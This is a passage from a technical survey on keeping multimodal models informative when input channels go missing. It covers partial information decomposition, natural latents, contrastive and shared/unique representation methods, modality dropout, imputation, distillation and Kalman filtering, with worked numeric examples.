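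The limit applies to facts that vary from case to case. A model that has only worked in one building can store the floor plan in its parameters, and losing a camera does not erase it. Training also teaches the model how the channels relate to Y, which it needs to know to interpret the remaining readings. An agent with a memory can also use its earlier observations as inputs, which raises the limit.

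Filling in a missing channel adds no new information, because the model computes the replacement from the channels that remain. If the first two sensors both read 1, the model may reasonably fill in 1 for the third. But treating that value as a real reading would wrongly lower the estimated risk of error from 1.2% to 0.14%.

The absence of a channel can itself be evidence. Suppose hazards occur in 1% of cases, and a sensor drops out in half of all hazards but in only 1% of other cases. Its absence then raises the probability of a hazard from 1% to 34%. An encoder can use this evidence only if XA includes an indicator that the channel is missing.

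### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

How much a missing channel would have added depends on how the information about Y is spread over the channels. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two channels carry about Y into four amounts. Redundant information R is available from either channel. Unique information, U1 or U2, is available from one channel only. Synergistic information S appears only when both channels are present. The amounts satisfy

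I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S
I(X1;Y) = R + U1
I(X2;Y) = R + U2

If channel 2 fails, R + U1 remains and U2 + S is lost.

The noisy sensors overlap heavily, so a single one still carries more than half of the information that all three provide. Unique information is carried by only one channel and is lost when that channel is missing. Suppose a camera and a thermometer monitor a machine, and Y is whether the machine is too hot, which is true half of the time. If only the thermometer registers this, the camera can be lost without losing any information about Y, but losing the thermometer removes all of it.

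As an example of synergy, let Y be the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, X1 and X2. Y is independent of each bit on its own, so losing either one leaves no information about Y. Any check on whether two records match can have this structure. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

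| Y | Both channels | Only channel 1 | Only channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit, reported by two noisy sensors | 0.742 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Overheating, with a thermometer (1) and a camera (2) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or of two fair bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last row depends on the bits being fair. If X1 is 1 in 90% of cases and the model has learned this in training, it can predict Y from X2 alone with 90% accuracy, and X2 carries 0.531 bits of information about Y.

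The three kinds of information also differ in how often they are available. If each of two channels fails independently 10% of the time, redundant information is available 99% of the time, unique information 90% and synergistic information 81%. If the channels share a power supply and always fail together, all three figures are 90%, so redundancy gives no protection.

### Why the decomposition has no agreed measure

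The three equations contain four unknowns, so they do not determine the amounts. For two of the noisy sensors, the equations fix only the difference R − S, at 0.320 bits. One solution has 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits of unique information per sensor and no synergy. Another has 0.531 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.211 bits of synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues' 2014 definition, which Choi and colleagues use in their study of missing data, gives the second solution because both sensors have the same statistical relationship to Y. Under this definition, the synergy is the extra confidence that comes from seeing whether the two readings agree.

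Calculating the amounts requires a further definition, usually of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Much of the dispute goes back to a case in which Y is a copy of two independent fair bits. Williams and Beer's measure assigns the bits 1 bit of redundancy because each provides the same amount of information about Y, even though the bits have nothing in common and the information they provide is different. Critics wanted a measure that gives zero here. But most researchers also want the result to stay the same when the four values of Y are relabelled, for example as A, B, C and D, even though Y then no longer looks like a pair.

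Several of these desired properties conflict. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure can combine non-negative amounts of information, a chain rule for targets with several parts, and invariance under relabelling. Some researchers accept negative amounts and interpret them as misinformation.

With three or more channels, the parts need not add up to the total information. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates a proof that uses two fair bits, their exclusive-or, and a target made up of all three. Each bit can be learned directly or from the other two, so the decomposition counts 1 bit for each, or 3 bits in total, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems whose parts are all identical but whose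 total information differs. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for two channels to 18 for three and 166 for four.

A designer can calculate how much information is lost with a channel without settling the dispute. For two channels, losing channel 2 removes U2 + S, which equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;X2|X1) under any measure that satisfies the three equations. For the copied bits, Williams and Beer's measure counts the lost bit as synergy and their critics' measures count it as unique, but 1 of the 2 bits remains under either. Conditional mutual information also gives the loss for any number of channels. The decomposition is still useful for describing what a training method preserves.

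### Natural latents

Redundancy can also be a requirement on the latent itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when two agents with different internal models must share a concept. They call a latent Z natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the channels are independent given Z.
- Redundancy: each channel alone determines Z.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and given that temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are independent.

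Both conditions have approximate versions. The mediation error ε_med is the conditional total correlation, which measures the dependence that remains among the channels given the latent Z. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Z that any single channel leaves, so H(Z|Xm) ≤ ε_red for every m.

The central theorem concerns two latents. If W satisfies mediation for two channels and Z satisfies redundancy for the same channels, then W approximately determines Z:

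H(Z|W) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose each channel determines Z exactly, so Z is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. The channels are independent given W, so these two functions are too. The functions are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Z is therefore constant given W, which means that W determines Z.

Now suppose one agent, Alice, uses the latent Z and another, Bob, uses W. The theorem on translation assumes that both agents divide their observations into X1 and X2 in the same way, assign the same probabilities to them, and use latents that satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that Z is a function of W, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Z is natural. The "only if" part holds because a copy of either channel satisfies mediation, so Bob could use X1 or X2 as his latent. Alice can therefore be certain only if Z is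 a function of each channel.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

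For the noisy sensors, Y satisfies mediation exactly, but one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y. The theorem guarantees only that another agent's latent leaves at most 0.938 bits of uncertainty about Y. Y has 1 bit of entropy, so this bound is very weak. No exact natural latent exists for these sensors, because their readings have no Gács–Körner common part.

Losing one sensor out of three is a milder test than keeping only one. The paper informally describes a similar case, in which any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. With one sensor missing, 0.258 bits of uncertainty about Y remain, compared with 0.138 when all three work. The condition therefore holds only roughly, even in this weaker form.

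Grouping observations, as the paper recommends for the die, tightens the proven error bound, which grows with the number of observations treated separately. With ten of the sensors in two groups of five, each group leaves only 0.043 bits of uncertainty about Y, so the bound falls to 0.086 bits and covers the loss of a whole group.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems which must reason robustly despite faults in individual inputs will tend to track natural latents. This is a conjecture about trained systems, while the theorems concern ideal Bayesian agents whose predictions already agree. A natural latent also excludes unique information by definition, so it can never include the machine's temperature, which only the thermometer registers.

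### Keeping what is shared or keeping everything

Contrastive training of the kind CLIP uses mostly keeps information that the channels share. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out which information survives when captions are incomplete or wrong. In their example, the caption for a picture of a large black cat mentions a red cat. It omits the size and gets the colour wrong, so the two channels share only the shape. They prove that if captions systematically omit some properties and randomly alter others, the learned representation contains exactly the remaining properties. The proof assumes unlimited data and smooth, invertible relationships between the properties and the channels.

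This filtering is useful if the omitted properties are unstable, such as a photographic style that changes between training and use, but harmful if a task needs them. It helps in a similar way when one channel is missing, because a property that both channels record is still available from the other.

As a rough model, suppose two channels each fail independently with probability p, and Z has room for either a shared fact, which both channels carry, or a unique fact, which only one carries. The shared fact is available with probability 1 − p² and the unique fact with probability 1 − p, so the shared fact is available 1 + p times as often. At a failure rate of 10%, the unique fact is therefore the better choice if it is more than 1.1 times as valuable. This makes rare failures a weak reason to discard unique information. The case for shared information is stronger if channels fail mostly during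 hazards, because p is then high just when the information matters.

Z can keep both shared and unique information if it has room. A predictor may still come to depend on the unique information and do badly without it, like the models of Sui and colleagues that learned to rely on images. Training therefore has to preserve the unique information and also prepare the predictor for its absence.

### CoMM

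Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, designed a method called CoMM to capture all three kinds of information in one representation. Each channel has its own encoder, and a transformer, a network that lets all the encoded pieces interact, merges the outputs into Z. A training step for M channels has four parts:

1. The program alters the complete input at random in two ways, for example by cropping the images and masking words.
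2. It also makes M reduced inputs, each with every channel masked except one.
3. The network computes a representation of each of these M + 2 inputs.
4. A contrastive loss increases the mutual information between the two altered versions, and between each single-channel version and both altered versions.

Comparing the two altered inputs can capture R + U1 + U2 + S, because both contain every channel. This requires alterations that preserve everything relevant to Y and nothing else, although Y is unknown during training. Comparing a single channel with the complete input captures R plus that channel's unique information. Dufumier and colleagues prove that, for an optimal network, I(Zi;Y) = I(Xi;Y), where Zi is the representation of channel i alone. When only one channel remains, an ideal CoMM would therefore keep all the information about Y that the channel contains, which is the most the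 data-processing inequality allows.

They tested it on pairs of images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and colours. Both images in a pair have the same shape, so shape is redundant, while each image's texture is unique to it. In a third, synergistic task, the model must decide whether the texture of one image matches the colour of the other according to a fixed list. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen Z. The last column gives the highest accuracy any method could reach if the image in question were missing.

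| Task | CoMM | CoMM with linear fusion | Chance | Limit with the image missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 99.9% | 99.7% | 10% | 100% |
| Texture | 87.8% | 81.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Texture and colour match | 71.9% | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |

Training that only aligned the two images kept the shape and removed the rest. Linear fusion could not capture the synergy because no linear function computes an exclusive-or. CoMM itself reached only 71.9%, and *SynCo* (2026) builds on CoMM to learn synergy better. These accuracies are for complete pairs, so they show what Z contains when both channels work. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models choose which data to acquire, tests similar image pairs with one image at a time and notes the same 10% ceiling for a texture that appears only in the other image.

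The single-channel comparisons, which matter most for missing channels, also contribute most to performance on real data. Dufumier and colleagues predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries, with F1 scores of 60.7 using these comparisons alone, 54.9 using only the comparison of complete inputs, and 61.5 using both. The task depends on both channels, since classifiers using CLIP's published representations scored 58.9 with poster and plot, 51.5 with the poster alone, and 51.0 with the plot alone.

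CoMM does not separate the three kinds of information within Z, so an operator who loses a channel cannot tell from Z which parts have become unreliable.

### MultiLoReFT

Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026), in *MultiLoReFT*, store shared and unique information separately. Their method starts from two encoders that already exist, each trained on a single channel, and leaves them unchanged. If h1 is the first encoder's output, small trainable networks adjust it within two subspaces, one for shared content and one for content unique to that channel. Writing Ps and P1 for the projections onto these subspaces and fs and f1 for the networks, the adjusted output is

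Φ1 = h1 + Psᵀ(fs(h1) − Ps h1) + P1ᵀ(f1(h1) − P1 h1)

The shared part of channel 1 is PsΦ1 and its unique part is P1Φ1. Channel 2 has its own networks and unique subspace but uses the same Ps. The shared latent averages the shared parts of the channels present, so it remains defined if one channel is missing.

Training uses no task labels. One loss term reduces the statistical dependence between the shared and unique parts and between the two unique parts, and another keeps the shared subspace perpendicular to the unique ones. A contrastive term trains the model to match the unique part of one channel, combined with the shared part of the other, to the first channel's original output. For example, the video's unique part and the audio's shared part are matched to the original video output. Training also removes dimensions that carry little information. On recordings of actors speaking, this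 cut each subspace from 700 dimensions to between 32 and 42.

Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the separation on these recordings by training classifiers on each part:

| Fact | Shared part | Video part | Audio part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence spoken | 68.5% | 24.5% | 99.2% |
| Actor's sex | 90.1% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Actor's race | 50.1% | 85.7% | 50.6% |

Each fact is easiest to predict from the part of the representation expected to contain it, but the separation is incomplete. The shared part identifies the sentence in 68.5% of cases, perhaps because lip movements reveal some of the words or because audio information leaked into it. On simulated data, where the true factors are known, the two unique parts predicted a shared four-way label with 82.0% and 61.5% accuracy. With two competing methods, almost all the information about that label leaked into the unique parts.

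To test the effect of a missing channel, the researchers trained classifiers on one channel alone, using either the original output h or the adjusted output Φ. On simulated data, the actors' recordings and a humour-detection dataset, Φ gave higher accuracy whichever channel was missing. Because Φ is a function of h, it cannot contain more information about Y than h does, by the data-processing inequality. The gain must come from making the information easier for a simple classifier to use, which the method learned to do from paired examples. The researchers compared Φ only with the unadjusted encoders, not with other methods for missing channels.

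The fixed encoders also limit accuracy. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the video and audio encoders with stronger ones, accuracy at recognizing emotions from both channels rose from 46.0% to 76.0%. With more than two channels, the division into shared and unique parts becomes ambiguous. Information that two channels share but a third lacks has no subspace of its own, even though it would survive the loss of either of the two.

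### Does separate storage help?

If a representation stores a channel's unique part separately, a model can generate that part when the channel is missing. *MUST* (2026), which predicts cancer patients' survival from tissue images and genetic data, computes the shared part from the available channel and uses it to generate the missing unique part with a diffusion model, which builds a sample from noise much as a flow model does. The generated part may give the predictor the kind of input it was trained on, but it cannot add information about the patient that the available channel lacks. The paper describes the two channels as mostly complementary because their representations have low cosine similarity (0.03 to 0.31). Cosine similarity is a poor measure of shared information, but if the description is right, much of the generated part is a guess.

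The training terms do not always ensure that the features are useful either. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) gives each channel shared and specific features and makes a separate prediction for each channel from both, so that the model can work with any subset of channels. To keep the specific features distinctive, it requires that a classifier be able to identify the channel from them. A constant tag for each channel would meet that requirement without containing any information about the situation, so the useful content has to come from the task's classification loss.

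*UrbanFusion* (2025) states that representations of places should ideally keep redundant, unique and synergistic information and accept any subset of channels. It is unclear whether elaborate designs come closer to this ideal than simple ones. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compared three methods for missing channels with a simple baseline called SimBaMM on the hospital data that Saporta and colleagues had used. One of the three, ShaSpec, separates shared and specific features. None of the three reliably beat the baseline at any rate of missing data. The paper suggests that some methods were developed under unrealistic conditions. The public code for IMDer, another of the three, comes with instructions to start from a model trained on the complete dataset and then fine-tune it on the same data with channels removed, which means the model has already learned from the values that are supposed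 to be missing.

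## Removing channels in training and filling them in

Three specialised methods failed to beat a simple baseline reliably on hospital data, so simple remedies are worth examining. A designer can replace missing data with a fixed value, estimate it, or remove channels at random during training. A designer can also train a model that receives partial input to imitate one that receives full input, or give each channel its own predictor. Most of these remedies need only small changes to an ordinary classifier. An objective based on total correlation or conditional independence has to outperform them to justify its extra complexity.

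### Placeholders

A neural network usually expects inputs of a fixed size, so a missing channel has to be filled with something. The simplest fillers are zeros and the channel's average in the training data. *Cross-Modal Alignment via Variational Copula Modelling* (2025), for instance, uses zeros for missing chest X-rays and clinical notes in both training and testing.

The value used to fill in a missing channel can change the model's prediction. In the example of three one-bit sensors, a model trained on complete readings can compute the log-odds of Y by adding 2.2 for each sensor that reads 1 and subtracting 2.2 for each that reads 0. If the third sensor is missing and the other two read 1, filling in a 0 counts as a real reading and cancels one of the 1s, so the model gives Y = 1 a probability of 90% instead of the correct 98.8%. If the other two read 0, the filled-in value counts as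 a third 0 and makes the model overconfident that Y = 0.

Filling in the average reading, 0.5, gives the right answer both times because each sensor's evidence is added to the log-odds separately, and 0.5 adds nothing. If Y is instead the exclusive-or of two bits, an input of 0.5 is unlike anything in the training data, and a neural network may output almost any probability for it.

A learned placeholder is a vector that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. It differs from real readings, so it also signals that the channel is missing. Training can adjust it only if some examples lack the channel.

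### Modality dropout

Modality dropout creates such examples by deleting channels from complete ones. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it draws a subset A of the channels, for instance by dropping each channel with probability r and drawing again if none remains.
3. It replaces the dropped channels with placeholders.
4. The model predicts Y, and the program computes the log loss.
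5. The program adjusts the model and any learned placeholders to lower the loss.

If π(A) is the probability of drawing subset A, training minimises

Σ_A π(A) E[−log₂ p(Y|XA)]

where p is the model's prediction. The lowest possible value is Σ π(A) H(Y|XA), which a sufficiently flexible model reaches by giving the correct probabilities of Y for every subset that training draws. Its representation then keeps as much information about Y as the data-processing inequality allows. With unlimited labelled data and perfect optimisation, no other objective can do better on those subsets.

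However, the loss rewards keeping only the information that helps with the training task, so a representation trained to detect pedestrians may discard what it would need to detect ice. Subsets that training never draws don't affect the loss, and rare ones barely affect it. If training drops each of five channels independently with 10% probability, a given channel is the only one left in about 9 of every 100,000 examples. A model with limited capacity also has to compromise between subsets, and r determines how, so a dropout baseline with a badly chosen r is weak.

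Random deletion also trains the model to treat a channel's absence as uninformative. In the earlier example of a sensor that often drops out during hazards, a model trained by random deletion from complete examples would leave the probability of a hazard at 1% when the sensor drops out, although it should rise to 34%.

Some variants change the placeholder or the choice of channel. Gu and colleagues, who work with medical data, argue that the fixed placeholders of traditional modality dropout limit its benefit. In *ModalImmune*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) select the channel to attack by how much its removal changes the prediction loss. They then train the predictor without that channel and push the channel's own representation towards noise. This trains the predictor more often without influential channels but less often without the others, which may be the ones that fail.

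### Filling in the missing values

Imputation estimates the missing channel from the available ones and passes the estimate to a model that expects complete input. The correct prediction is an average over all the values that the missing channel could have had:

p(y|xA) = ∫ p(y|xA,xm) p(xm|xA) dxm

Imputing a single value x̂m replaces this average with p(y|xA,x̂m). The two are equal if the prediction is linear in xm and x̂m is the conditional mean of xm given xA. They can differ when the prediction depends on a threshold, because it is then far from linear.

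Suppose a boiler is in danger when its pressure exceeds 100 bar, and the pressure gauge fails. Readings from the other instruments suggest a normal distribution for the pressure, with a mean of 80 bar and a standard deviation of 10. The probability of danger is then 2.3%, but a model that receives the single value 80 predicts no danger. Multiple imputation draws many values from the distribution and averages the model's predictions for them. About 23 of 1,000 draws would exceed 100 bar, so the average would be about 2.3%, which is correct if the distribution is right.

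### Predicting the latent

Generating a whole X-ray or sound recording takes a lot of compute, and much of the detail doesn't matter for the task. Many methods therefore predict only the latent that the missing channel's encoder would have produced. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Crossmodal Proxy Tokens* (2025) estimates a single summary vector for the missing channel from the available one, with little change to the existing encoders. It reports better results than 12 recent methods on four datasets.

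*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) fills in a missing channel by converting the latent of the most similar available channel into a substitute. In tests on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, with channels masked at probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7, predictions of death and readmission improved by close to 3% over the best earlier method. The new model also had different encoders, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the substitution alone.

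Latent prediction can fail in a way that predicting raw data cannot. If f is the predictor, its squared error splits into two parts:

E‖f(zA) − zm‖² = E‖f(zA) − E[zm|zA]‖² + E‖zm − E[zm|zA]‖²

The last term is the variation in zm that the available channels cannot predict. No predictor can reduce it if the target encoder is fixed. But training that also adjusts the encoder can lower the error by making zm vary less.

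Suppose a model uses one of the one-bit sensors to predict the latent of another, and that latent is the second sensor's reading, 0 or 1. The two sensors disagree 18% of the time, so the lowest possible squared error is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. If the encoder outputs 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, the error falls to 0.0015. If it always outputs 0, the error is zero but the latent contains no information, which is called representation collapse. The incentive to collapse is strongest for the channels that are hardest to predict.

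A common safeguard against collapse is to hold the prediction target fixed. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) hides an observed channel and predicts its latent from the other channels, without letting the prediction error adjust the target. Collapse then no longer lowers this part of the loss. But the best single prediction is still an average over the possible latents, so it doesn't show the uncertainty, just as a single imputed pressure doesn't. *CAPE-JEPA* (2026), a study of matching satellite images across sensors, reports that single-output predictors fail most severely between radar and optical images. It attributes this to speckle, a grainy noise in radar images that cannot be predicted from any other sensor's images.

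*Preventing Representation Collapse in Latent Prediction via Context-Conditional Alignment under Missing Modalities* presents CEPA, a method that addresses collapse in two ways. During training, it masks parts of the input in patterns derived from the data and requires the latents to reconstruct the observed channels, which a constant latent cannot do. It also aligns the distribution of latents given the available context. This helps because a constant latent lacks the spread of real latents in the same context.

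The paper tests CEPA on MIMIC data that combine measurements over time, chest X-rays and clinical notes. It reports that CEPA consistently outperformed earlier methods on four prediction tasks, and that both the adaptive masking and the alignment contributed. These tests measure prediction accuracy, so they don't show whether the spread of the imputed latents matches the real uncertainty.

### Teachers and separate predictors

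In distillation, a teacher model with all the channels trains a student that has only some of them. A typical loss is the divergence of the teacher's prediction from the student's:

E D(pT(y|X)‖pS(y|XA))

The best student averages the teacher's predictions over the possible values of the missing channels, weighted by how likely those values are given the channels it has. Suppose two of the one-bit sensors read 1 and the student lacks the third. In 89% of such cases the third sensor also reads 1, and the teacher gives Y = 1 a probability of 99.9%. In the other 11% it reads 0, and the teacher gives Y = 1 a probability of 90%. The weighted average is 98.8%, which is the correct probability given only the first two sensors.

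With a perfect teacher, distillation therefore has the same optimum as modality dropout. But the student may need fewer examples with distillation, because the teacher's probabilities vary less than the labels, which can only be 0 or 1. If the teacher is imperfect, the student also learns its errors. MUNITE's self-distillation works the same way, but with latents instead of predictions.

Late fusion gives each channel its own predictor and combines only their outputs, leaving out the predictors whose channels are missing. If the predictors are trained separately, none can learn to depend on another's channel. Adding their log-odds, with the prior counted only once, is correct if the channels are conditionally independent given Y. In that case, averaging their probabilities gives too little weight to agreement between predictors. Neither rule can compute an exclusive-or of two channels, because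 each predictor by itself gives 50%.

### Joint training and the cost of a missing channel

Joint training can itself make a missing channel more costly, as Sui and colleagues found when they compared joint models with text-only ones. They define two measures of robustness:

- The missing-modality gap is the joint model's score with both channels minus its score without the images.
- The unimodal robustness gap is the text-only model's score minus the joint model's score without the images.

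The difference between the missing-modality gap and the unimodal robustness gap is how much a joint model with images outperforms a text-only model. Averaged over the 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, the unimodal robustness gap is 3.31 F1 points, about 70% of the missing-modality gap. That share of the loss is avoidable, since a text-only model does not have it when given the same remaining input.

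The largest loss occurred on SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether an image supports a sentence. A model with cross-attention, which lets each channel's features draw on the other's, lost 20.29 points when the images were missing, leaving it 15.50 points below the text-only model. The text-only model's score of 81.85 is suspiciously high for a task about images. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the sentences can give away the answer, but they report the same pattern on datasets without such clues.

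The researchers explain the loss geometrically. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the leading singular vectors of W are the input directions that affect the output most. The angle between these directions in the joint model and in the text-only model measures how far joint training has rotated the layer. Across the 27 combinations, larger angles in the layers where the channels interact were associated with larger missing-modality gaps, with a correlation of 0.91 after the values were standardised within each type of architecture. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the angle was about 16° in one interaction layer and 2° or less in the final classifier.

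To test whether the rotation matters, Sui and colleagues partly reversed it. Their method, Geodesic Unlearning, selects one layer and turns its eight leading input directions three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model, along the shortest path. The joint model needs no further training. They also trained models from scratch with Dual CE, which adds the loss on each complete example to half the loss on the same example without its image. Dual CE amounts to modality dropout that uses both versions of every example instead of picking one at random.

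The table gives F1 scores on SNLI-VE without images, with the scores on complete input in brackets:

| Architecture | Text-only model | Joint model | Geodesic Unlearning | Dual CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 81.85 | 66.35 (86.64) | 74.41 (86.53) | 79.92 (85.70) |
| CLIP with averaging | 76.52 | 74.15 (76.62) | 75.58 (75.65) | 76.31 (75.22) |
| BLIP-2 | 77.51 | 70.64 (81.72) | 70.65 (81.73) | 75.05 (81.19) |

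Dual CE did best of the three joint models whenever the images were missing. It closed 88% of the unimodal robustness gap with cross-attention, 91% with CLIP and 64% with BLIP-2, but lost 0.5 to 1.4 points on complete input. Geodesic Unlearning usually lost less on complete input and took less computing time, but it had almost no effect on BLIP-2. Rotation in a single layer therefore cannot explain the whole problem. On multiple-choice questions about images, the edit raised accuracy without images from 38.9% to 41.1% and lowered accuracy with images from 50.8% to 47.4%.

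The text-only model beat every joint model when the images were missing. Geodesic Unlearning already needs a text-only model as its reference, so a designer with enough memory could keep both it and the joint model and switch between them. This takes at most three models for two channels, but many channels have too many combinations for it to be practical, and a single model that handles every subset becomes more attractive.

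Sui and colleagues also compared three specialised methods, SMIL, Flex-MoE and DyMo, with an ordinary joint model that received a placeholder for the missing image. Across three datasets, the specialised methods beat the joint model in only two of nine comparisons. The test put them at a disadvantage because they are often used with more channels, only some of which are missing.

### RePercENT

Rizou, Frossard and Thanou (2026), in *RePercENT*, tested an information-theoretic method directly against modality dropout. For every pair of channels i and j, their network splits the representation of channel i into a part shared with j and a part that j lacks. It computes both parts from i alone, so they remain available when j is missing.

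The training objective for the shared part is

I(sij;Xj) − β I(sij;Xi|Xj)

where sij is the shared part computed from channel i. The first term rewards information about the other channel, and the second penalises content that only channel i can explain. To estimate the penalty, the program measures the divergence between the two channels' distributions for the shared part, much like the pull between encoders in MVTCAE. Further terms preserve each channel's unique information and reduce its overlap with the shared part. The pairwise scheme produces 760 parts for 20 channels, far fewer than one for each combination of channels.

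The test used microscope slides and molecular data to classify tumours into ten types. Rizou and colleagues reduced the share of patients with slides from 100% to 0% and always kept the molecular data. They compared RePercENT with late fusion by averaging and with early fusion trained using either mean imputation or modality dropout. Each comparison method used either the original representations from existing encoders or representations from ClipSur, a contrastive model with a similar number of parameters to RePercENT.

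The scores of all the baselines fell sharply as more slides were removed, including those trained with modality dropout. RePercENT's score stayed substantially higher at every level of removal. Scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the ten tumour types so that rare types count as much as common ones.

Rizou and colleagues attribute the losses to the baselines' reliance on combining channels, but that explanation doesn't fit late fusion well, because its separate molecular predictor works the same way with or without a slide. Late fusion's score can fall far only if the molecular predictor is much weaker by itself. RePercENT's advantage may therefore come partly from better molecular features. In a related test with molecular data alone, it raised accuracy on one type of kidney cancer from 2.8% to 62.2%, and on lower-grade brain tumours from 2.9% to 52.8%. The comparison with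 ClipSur controls for the size of the added network, but contrastive alignment may have discarded information unique to the molecular data.

Varying the share of patients with slides also adds less evidence than it seems to. Each patient has either both channels or molecular data alone, so there are only two patterns of availability. If slides are missing at random and the model stays the same, expected accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracies on the two patterns, so it changes linearly with that share. Macro-F1 may not change exactly linearly, but its values at the two endpoints still provide most of the information.

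### Comparisons with the information-theoretic objectives

No published test appears to compare a total correlation objective, or one that requires conditional independence, with well-tuned modality dropout on the same data. RePercENT comes closest, but its objective separates shared from unique information in pairs of channels and doesn't maximise the reduction in total correlation.

The MVTCAE experiments provide indirect evidence, because one of the models it outperformed, MVAE, resembles a generative form of modality dropout. But MVAE learns to reconstruct its inputs without labels, whereas ordinary modality dropout trains directly on the task. The other main tests mostly compare contrastive methods with each other or generative models with each other.

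If the designer has plenty of labels and knows which channels may fail, modality dropout already trains the model toward the best possible prediction for each subset of channels. The theory suggests that an objective that preserves dependence among channels is most likely to help when labels are scarce or the target Y is unknown during training. Many information-theoretic methods, including CoMM and MVTCAE, also train on partial inputs, so a fair comparison would train the dropout model on the same partial inputs. Any remaining difference would then come from the objective.

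Few tests include patterns of loss that were absent from training. Dual CE was trained with the same images missing as in Sui and colleagues' tests. *Buffer Replay Enhances the Robustness of Multimodal Learning under Missing-Modality* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same missing rates in training and testing. With text missing from 90% of the examples in a film-genre dataset, its method scored an F1 of 50.05, against 49.26 for the strongest competing method and 40.31 for the basic CLIP model. These figures show how well the methods adapt to a known shortage of text, but not how they perform when a different channel fails.

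MVTCAE faced a harder test in this respect, because its training included no term for the combinations of two to four PolyMNIST images on which the researchers later tested it. A stronger test would use channels that share less information than those images do. It would also train a dropout model on only single channels and complete inputs, then test that model and MVTCAE on the combinations in between.

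## Keeping an agent's internal state informative over time

Most of the methods so far compute Z from one set of readings. If only a camera shows where an obstacle is, a classifier that loses the camera can't locate the obstacle. A robot that lost the camera a second ago can still use its stored record of where the obstacle was and how far it has moved since. Its past readings and actions raise the data-processing limit on how much information its state can contain about the obstacle.

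Remembering past readings helps even when no channel is missing. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) simulates a point that circles the origin at 0.4 radians per step, with a noisy sensor that reads only one of its two coordinates. A single reading cannot show whether that coordinate is rising or falling. A network predicting one step ahead had a mean squared error of 0.165 when given only the latest reading and 0.009 when given the latest eight.

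Errors are also more serious when a system acts. A robot that misjudges the position of its gripper moves to the wrong place and has to make its next decision from there, whereas a classifier's mistake affects one answer.

### State-space models and the Kalman filter

A state-space model has two parts. The transition model predicts the state Zt from the previous state Zt−1 and the action Ut−1. The observation model describes what each sensor would read in a given state. At every step, the program predicts the new state, then corrects the prediction with whatever readings arrive, or keeps it unchanged if none do.

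When both parts are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter computes the exact answer. Suppose a cart moves 5 metres along a track at each step. Wheel slip adds random error with variance 1, and a position sensor has error variance 2. The current estimate is 10 metres, with variance 1. The filter predicts 15 metres, with variance 1 + 1 = 2. If the sensor then reads 17 metres, the prediction and the reading are equally precise, so the new estimate is their average, 16 metres, with variance 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. This update is again a product of experts, with the prediction as one expert.

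The table continues the example through three missing readings, with variances in brackets.

| Step | Reading | Prediction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 (2) | 16 (1) |
| 2 | missing | 21 (2) | 21 (2) |
| 3 | missing | 26 (3) | 26 (3) |
| 4 | missing | 31 (4) | 31 (4) |
| 5 | 39 | 36 (5) | 38.1 (1.43) |
| 6 | 43 | 43.1 (2.43) | 43.1 (1.10) |

Each missing reading adds 1 to the variance of the estimate. By step 4 the variance has quadrupled, which raises the estimate's entropy by 1 bit. When the readings return, the filter gives the first one a weight of 71% instead of the usual 50%, because its prediction has become less reliable. After two readings, the variance is within 10% of its normal level.

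If the sensor instead fails silently and sticks at 17, the estimate stalls at 22 metres while the cart keeps moving, and the filter's variance stays at 1. But the filter now predicts a reading of 27 at every step and receives 17. With a working sensor, the gap should have a standard deviation of 2, so a gap of 10 is strong evidence of a fault. Memory therefore lets the agent check a sensor even when no other sensor measures the same thing.

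### Fuse2Control

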